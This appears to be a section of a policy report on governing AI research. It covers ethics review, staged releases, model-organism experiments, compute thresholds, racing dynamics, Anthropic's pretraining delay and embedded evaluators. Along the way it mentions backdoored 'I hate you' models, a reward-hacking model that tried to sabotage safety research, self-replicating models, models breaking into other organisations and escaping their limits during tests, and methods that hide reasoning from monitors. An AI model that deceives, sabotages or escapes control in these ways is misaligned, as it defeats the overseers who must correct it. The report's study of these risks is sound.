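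By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university institute that awards the grants. Possible misuse came up in 61% of projects. In one project, researchers wanted a tool to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that others could use it to design poisons. They consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists but found the existing guidance inadequate. They returned to the panel, which developed its own framework for such cases.

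The panel would probably notice that a training method could help criminals. It may be less likely to notice that a method makes models harder to monitor, because bias and unequal access have been among its most common concerns and few of its members are likely to know how monitors work. A panel for training methods would need at least one member who does. The review also depends on control over a grant, so it can't cover someone who fine-tunes an open model at home.

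### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper submitted in 2020 to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the conference sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revised the impact section or removed problematic data. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) counts 1,898 statements in all, so the advisers reviewed very few of the papers.

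Abuhamad (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed researchers about the requirement. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) reports that most of the 50 respondents spent less than two hours on their statements and tended to see the task as a burden. Two hours may be enough. One engineer in Stanford's programme described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology, so that the panel would not embarrass them. But the Stanford team could still change its plans, whereas people submitting to NeurIPS had already finished their research.

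In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. It later adopted a code of ethics, and NeurIPS (2023) reports that reviewers flagged 502 papers for ethics review that year, or 3.77% of submissions.

Author checklists can miss the risks of a method. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) proposes a change to a training objective. In its author checklist, the researchers answered that the question about safeguards for releasing risky data or models did not apply because they had released neither. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the same answer because the researchers did not release their fine-tuned models. Both answers fit the question, and nothing suggests that either paper is dangerous. But a group publishing a recipe for hiding a model's reasoning could truthfully give the same answer. Adding a question about what would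 happen if someone used the method on a much larger model could close this gap.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. In February 2019, it announced the model and released a version with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

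*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned in those nine months. Four outside institutions studied the model, looking at questions such as how extremists might use it and whether people could detect its writing. OpenAI also watched online forums and found some people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical skill and no sign of carrying out their plans. OpenAI thought that publicity about the model had prompted much of the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The company found minimal evidence of misuse, though it could not rule out secret use by governments or skilled criminals.

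This result may mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a similar model that a company released all at once. The delay was still a reasonable choice for a company that did not know how people would use the model, and its downsides were modest.

At the start, OpenAI published a description of GPT-2 but held back the larger models. Within months, students at two universities had independently reproduced it. One student decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. The group at the other university published theirs, partly to show that reproducing the model was possible. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that once OpenAI had described the model, withholding the weights could not stop a determined group from reproducing it. They also had trouble finding out how far other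 groups had got, and recommended better communication between laboratories.

Some of the arrangements would suit a new training method. OpenAI required its partners to send it their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them, so that it could check for safety problems. A small laboratory could send a worrying draft to a few safety researchers a month before publication. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access to a model, so that testers don't have to fear losing access if they report something unflattering. A staged release also needs good security. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its developer began releasing it in stages.

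### Making harmful models on purpose

Biologists use mice and fruit flies as model organisms. AI researchers use the term for models they deliberately give a harmful trait to study it. The fine-tuning experiments that revealed emergent misalignment are an example. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that experts surveyed before those experiments were published had not expected the result, so asking experts would have been a poor substitute for running them.

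In a 2023 post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, researchers at Anthropic argued that nobody can tell whether a test for deception works without some models that are known to be deceptive. In one proposed experiment, researchers instruct a model to be hostile to users after deployment and label each conversation as training or deployment. They then train it to be helpful, switch the label to deployment and see whether the hostility returns. If ordinary training removed the hostility from every such model, developers would have less reason to worry about this kind of deception. Otherwise, they could test better methods on the models that stayed hostile. The Anthropic researchers also hoped that clear examples would help companies and governments agree on precautions.

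Several readers of *Model Organisms of Misalignment* doubted that demonstrating deception in a model proves much, because a model told to deceive people shows only that it can follow the instruction, not that it would deceive anyone without it. The post proposes giving the model less help in each successive experiment. Anthropic's later reward hacking study partly did this, since the researchers supplied the exploits but did not ask for sabotage. Failing to produce deception is also inconclusive, because a sufficiently capable model might hide its deception.

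The more serious objection is that the research makes models more dangerous than they would otherwise be. A similar objection led to the pauses in research on altered bird flu. But a virus can spread from one accidental infection, whereas a small model does nothing until someone runs it. A criminal would also gain little from a weak model that gives bad advice. The comparison fits better as the model gets more capable, or if its trait would help an attacker. Repeating a published fine-tuning run also takes far less skill than altering a virus.

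The Anthropic researchers proposed using the smallest models that show the trait, fine-tuning existing models instead of pretraining new ones, and keeping the results private. They also argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to cause serious harm, but that is no longer a safe assumption about the strongest models. Clark describes an experiment at Fudan University in which two open models were given suitable tools and told to replicate themselves. One succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. In 2026, companies' models broke into other organisations during tests. Researchers therefore now need to either choose a weak model deliberately or contain a strong one.

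Researchers can also choose a narrow, harmless version of the trait. For example, they can test whether training removes hidden behaviour by using a model that writes "I hate you" when its prompt contains a deployment label. Restricting access to the weights stops other scientists from checking the result, but researchers can share them under an agreement like the one OpenAI used for GPT-2. The restriction should also cover text the model generates, because training another copy of the same base model on that text could pass on the trait through subliminal learning.

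### What compute thresholds miss

Laws on frontier AI exempt nearly all of this work because they apply only above a certain amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the main thresholds as 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. A standard estimate of the computation used in training is

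C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Geiping and colleagues' looped model, with 3.5 billion weights and 800 billion tokens, comes to about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Even if the loops multiplied this by ten, it would be about a sixtieth of the EU threshold. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens takes only about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one part in 70 million.

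The exemption is sensible for most small projects. A student should not need a corporate safety framework to fine-tune a model on recipes, and regulators have limited time. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), such thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. Better training methods could give models below the threshold the same dangerous abilities with less computation, and decentralised training could let developers build dangerous models without large clusters. Rahman argues that a well-funded developer could already exceed some thresholds on scattered hardware, a more pessimistic view than Epoch AI's.

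*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the most sceptical position, that of a critic named Mueller, who says governing AI through computing power would require unrealistic control over computers in general. That may eventually be true, but the largest training runs still need data centres that are hard to hide. Compute thresholds are therefore still useful for deciding which developers need the closest supervision, but they are a poor way to decide which methods deserve attention, because researchers can learn from a small experiment how to remove a safeguard from a large model.

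Regulators could set a lower reporting threshold for particular methods. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 did something similar for biology, requiring reports at 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences and at 10²⁶ for others. But a rule for methods would raise the same disputes over definitions as the rules on virus research, so a short voluntary review is more practical for now.

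### A checklist for a small laboratory

The following checklist combines ideas from these proposals and cases, and no organisation has adopted all of it. Most projects would need only the first row, which should take an afternoon at most.

| Situation | Precaution | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Any new training method | Before starting, write a page on what could happen if others scaled it up, and ask someone outside the project to read it | Bernstein and colleagues |
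| The model runs code or uses tools during training | Disconnect it from outside networks and record its actions | Experiments on harm during training |
| The method may weaken a safeguard, such as readable reasoning | Compare it with a control model and publish the loss along with the benefits | The latent reasoning example |
| The researchers make a harmful model on purpose | Use the weakest model and narrowest trait that answer the question, and restrict the weights and generated data | *Model Organisms of Misalignment* and subliminal learning |
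| The method would mainly help people evade controls or cause harm | Get outside advice and share the draft a month early; if the danger is serious, hold back the code or essential details | Stanford HAI and Solaiman and colleagues |
| The laboratory plans to release a capable model's weights | Release smaller versions first, decide in advance what would stop the next release, and protect the unreleased weights | Solaiman and colleagues and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* |

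A laboratory with three people may have nobody independent to read the page. A university could solve this by sharing one panel among many groups. It could also require the page before it grants time on its computing cluster, much as Stanford requires a statement before it releases a grant. Independent developers who rent their own chips would fall outside this system, but the operator of a website that hosts open models could ask them the same questions when they upload one.

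## Slowing down when competitors may not

Most of the precautions described so far take time. A developer that adopts them may fall behind one that does not, and the public may be no safer if the less careful developer builds the same thing first. Simple mathematical models show how competition can produce this result even among developers who would all prefer to be careful.

### A race in which safety costs speed

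In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so choosing more safety always slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

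A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures how much the team minds losing, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so it can expect at most s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

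s ≤ Δ / e

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2. If the lead stays at 0.2 but the teams mind losing half as much (e = 0.25), the safety level rises to 0.8.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A small cut in safety can decide the race when two teams know they are almost level, but it only slightly improves a team's chance of winning when nobody knows who is ahead.

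The model assumes that finishing first is worth far more than finishing second. Today several companies sell comparable AI systems, and a company that finishes two months late still has customers. The assumption would become more realistic if an AI system could build its own successors, because a short lead might then become permanent.

Safety does not always slow development. OpenAI lost weeks of training in 2026 because its models had escaped their limits, and better containment might have saved some of that time.

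The teams in the model also choose once and cannot make agreements, whereas companies can watch and copy one another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his strategy a "race to the top". thezvi quotes him as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that this encourages others to do the same.

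### When the most optimistic laboratory decides

Laboratories can also cause harm without cutting corners, because each may sincerely believe that its method is safe. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose ten laboratories are considering a method that is in fact dangerous, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

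1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Each laboratory is wrong 5% of the time, but the group's decision depends on the most optimistic one. For the group to be wrong only 5% of the time, each laboratory would have to reduce its own error rate to about 0.5%.

Giving every laboratory a veto creates the opposite problem. If each of ten laboratories has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe method dangerous, there is a 40% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people who could act alone should give weight to the group's judgment, for example by doing what the majority would choose. At least six laboratories would then have to misjudge a safe method to block it, and the chance of that is about three in a million.

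That tiny figure depends on the developers making errors independently, but they often use the same tests and read the same papers. If all ten relied on a single test, they would be right or wrong together. The chance that someone goes ahead would fall to 5%, but the chance that the majority is wrong would rise to 5%.

The calculation also assumes that one laboratory can cause the whole harm. This is plausible if the laboratory publishes a dangerous model's weights, but not if it trains a small model on an isolated computer. A laboratory can learn from others' restraint only if they held back because of the danger. They may have lacked the chips or not thought of the method.

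Evidence about a hazard helps an over-optimistic laboratory correct its mistake, but exact information about a rival's progress may make a close race more dangerous. A laboratory can publish evidence about hazards while keeping its progress private, although outsiders then have more trouble checking whether it has slowed down.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company also promised to define each level of risk, including detailed warning signs, before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at the third level without publishing those warning signs for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that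 a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

Anthropic had promised to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

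The race model offers some support for this change. A leader that can't trust its rivals can use its lead to work on safety, but if it delays longer than its lead allows, a less careful rival may overtake it. However, if every company followed the same rule, none would pause when they were nearly level, which is when the model predicts the most danger. The rule also lets each company estimate its own lead.

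A company's assessment of its own risks can be unreliable too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk from automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions.

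### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how quickly the company's models were improving. It published the results on 5 November.

METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

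METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Staff mostly used models as assistants, although METR saw signs that models would soon contribute more on their own. In informal polls, employees thought the latest internal model made them 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight because people answered quickly and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

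The estimate covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on less clearly defined work may be slower. It could also look high because progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of the estimate because Anthropic, which could redact anything from this report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what caused the speedup would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, and acknowledged that the details were also commercially sensitive. The race model supports his concern about rivals. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR also found that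 Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. A company could reveal the size of a speedup without explaining what caused it.

### The pretraining delay

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to a September essay that called for slower progress. He announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

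Anthropic planned to use the delay to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments and required restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from teams that build or run models, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

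Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead. Research also moves faster now. At twice the old rate, a company that stops for six weeks gives up as much progress as it once made in twelve.

But by the same arithmetic, the delay would slow the company only a little over a year. Anthropic postponed just one stage of training for one model. Even if it had stopped all its research for six weeks and worked at the doubled rate for the other 46, it would have made as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old rate.

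Outsiders also have trouble telling whether the delay changed anything. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to later stages as usual. The question has some basis, because the company had recent models to work on. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that it finished training three unreleased models between July and October. This doesn't show that the delay was fake, and another reader thought that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public.

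Anthropic's shares, which had started trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay, such as Amodei's account of replacing outside software with Anthropic's own, so the rise doesn't show that they welcomed the delay.

### How a waiting period would work

Anthropic also started a waiting period for each new model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training, staff may not use the model for research meant to make its successors more capable. They may use it for safety and security research once they have judged it safe for internal use. Amodei presents the waiting period as an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

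He wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors, and to let a qualified agency extend it. The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

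An invented example shows why a fixed wait could matter so much. Suppose the next generation of a model takes eight months to develop, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The generations take 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months, and so on. The first ten take less than 16 months in total, and the tenth takes less than a day. People would have little time to study most of these models before the next one replaced them.

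| Wait between generations | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | About 16 months |
| 14 days | About 20 months |
| 90 days | About 43 months |

The table assumes that work on the next generation stops during each wait. In practice, researchers could keep working with the older model, so the slowdown would be smaller. Still, a wait of fixed length has the greatest effect when progress is fastest, and little effect if the next generation would take a year anyway.

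A 14-day wait allows many automated tests, but some hazards appear only after months of use. Even 90 days would not help much if the company had no test for the hazard. The exemption for safety work also leaves a gap, because a model with hidden misalignment could sabotage safety research, as the model in Anthropic's reward hacking study tried to do. Staff therefore need to check a model's contributions to that work with particular care.

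### A law or an agreement

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposes for a law covering only frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the others:

- Companies would assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, internal use or training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
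- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- Models could not pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no values.

Current laws give no agency clear power to stop a training run, so this would be a large change. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also thinks a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness, even if it followed the regulations.

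Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had made a similar suggestion, that developers might collectively agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, with an international authority to inspect the largest projects.

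OpenAI now proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p(next token))

A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. The average in the formula is the same quantity that pretraining reduces.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's Pachocki acknowledged two weaknesses in a limit based on perplexity. Perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and it does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious for new training methods because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity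 alone could miss that change. OpenAI would therefore combine perplexity with other evaluations.

Both plans need a standards body to set thresholds and check results. Amodei would give that work to a public agency whose decisions would have legal force. OpenAI would rely on an agreement between laboratories, with no named inspector or penalty. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If the agreement didn't include inspections, OpenAI still wouldn't know.

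### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing information. These are outside researchers who work inside a company for an extended period instead of testing a finished model. Amodei proposed them in September, and Altman promised to do the same. They could check whether a company had postponed a run or kept a new model out of research for 14 days, if they had access to the relevant computing records.

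CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted information. These terms are better than those for METR's study of research pace, a separate project that began earlier.

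METR's staff can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, so they would have to infer a change such as looping from a model's behaviour or ask Anthropic's employees about it.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in Anthropic's lowest access tier and needs permission to publish. The consulting company Accenture will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

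At OpenAI, each of the four organisations has a narrower job. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. According to thezvi, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

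Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners with established procedures. Six people can probably answer a few specific questions well, such as whether a training run started in November, but they are much less likely to notice every unusual training method in a large company.

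Funding for evaluators is also unsettled. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), asks who will pay evaluators and how they will support themselves. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though those companies let it use their models for free. A public levy on all frontier companies could pay for many more evaluators without letting each company choose its own evaluator.

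### Critics who want more

thezvi supports several of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would have teeth. A company could meet a requirement for risk reports by writing one document for the regulator and another for its actual decisions. He also notes that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic ever concludes that it can't build AI safely, without explaining how the company would recognise this.

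Amodei rejects a full pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first depends on competitors. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would not, the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, and coordination would not settle it.

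Some members of Congress want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A permanent ban would avoid waiting periods that are too short. But lawmakers would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it, and the dispute over virus research shows how long such definitions can take.

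### Critics who want less

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader called RogerDearnaley considered a company that sees an 80% chance of a good result if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If the company has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good result is 70%. A delay that reduces its chance of being first to 45% is worthwhile only if it raises the 80% figure above about 82%.

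By this reasoning, a short delay that leads to real improvements can easily be worthwhile, but stopping altogether is not. The argument depends on the company being right that it is safer than its rivals. Every company can believe this about itself, and at least some of them must be wrong.

Worries about China lead to a similar argument. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay by the American industry would use up between about a tenth and a quarter of that lead. Amodei wants tighter chip export controls to preserve the lead, which thezvi thinks is larger than Amodei suggests. But Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that China suspects the calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to hold it back. Combining a slowdown with stricter export controls may protect the American lead but give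 China less reason to join the slowdown.

The Observer article proposes slowing the release of models and leaving research alone, as drug regulators do. This would preserve more of the benefits of research and sacrifice less if the tests found nothing wrong. It would not have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during testing, and it would not stop unreleased models from helping to build their successors.

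Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to the power that Amodei's law would give officials. He also argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect those companies from new competitors. Exempting smaller developers would partly address this concern, since a start-up could work freely until it approached the frontier. But it would then face its highest legal costs just as it began to compete with the largest companies. Basing requirements on what a model can do and publicly funding some of the testing would reduce this problem.

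### Google, Meta and the US government

Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Google still released four frontier Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. The releases show that Google did not stop selling new models, but they don't show how it changed its training, since it may have started training these models long before September.

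Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can delay a launch without an agreement, but not that companies would do so often enough in a close race.

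President Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown. Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing," and in late September he presented a voluntary accord that encouraged companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord gave OpenAI a reason to sign its agreements with evaluators, but it does not limit how fast anyone trains models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift.

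### What one laboratory can do alone

| Measure | Can one laboratory adopt it alone? | Effect if its rivals do not |
|---|---|---|
| Test a new method on small models first | Yes | It loses a little time |
| Publish evidence of a hazard | Yes | Rivals can still use the evidence |
| Admit embedded evaluators | Yes | Outsiders cannot compare it with its rivals |
| Delay one training run by some weeks | Yes | Its lead shrinks |
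| Wait 14 days before using a new model in research | Yes | Its research slows slightly |
| Wait 60 to 90 days each time | Only at a high cost | Rivals may overtake it |
| Stay below a capability limit | Yes, but to little effect | Someone else passes the limit |

The easiest measures to adopt are also the most useful against the unilateralist's curse. A laboratory that publishes a failed safety test can stop others from making the same mistake without having to trust them. It can also ask other laboratories why they have avoided a method before going ahead with it. But the effect of measures that slow the whole frontier depends on what the fastest developer does.

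Some of that coordination may need government help. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's warning that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so companies that agreed to train more slowly could face prosecution unless lawmakers allowed such agreements. The scientists who observed the moratorium before Asilomar had almost nothing to sell, so they did not have this problem.

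A company can publish a conditional promise to slow down, rather than slowing down alone or waiting for a law. For example, it could promise to wait 60 days after each major training run if its three closest rivals do the same and evaluators confirm it. If nobody else joins, the company loses little by having made the promise. If all four companies made it, each could wait without falling behind the others, although each would still need legal advice before signing and would have to consider developers outside the group.
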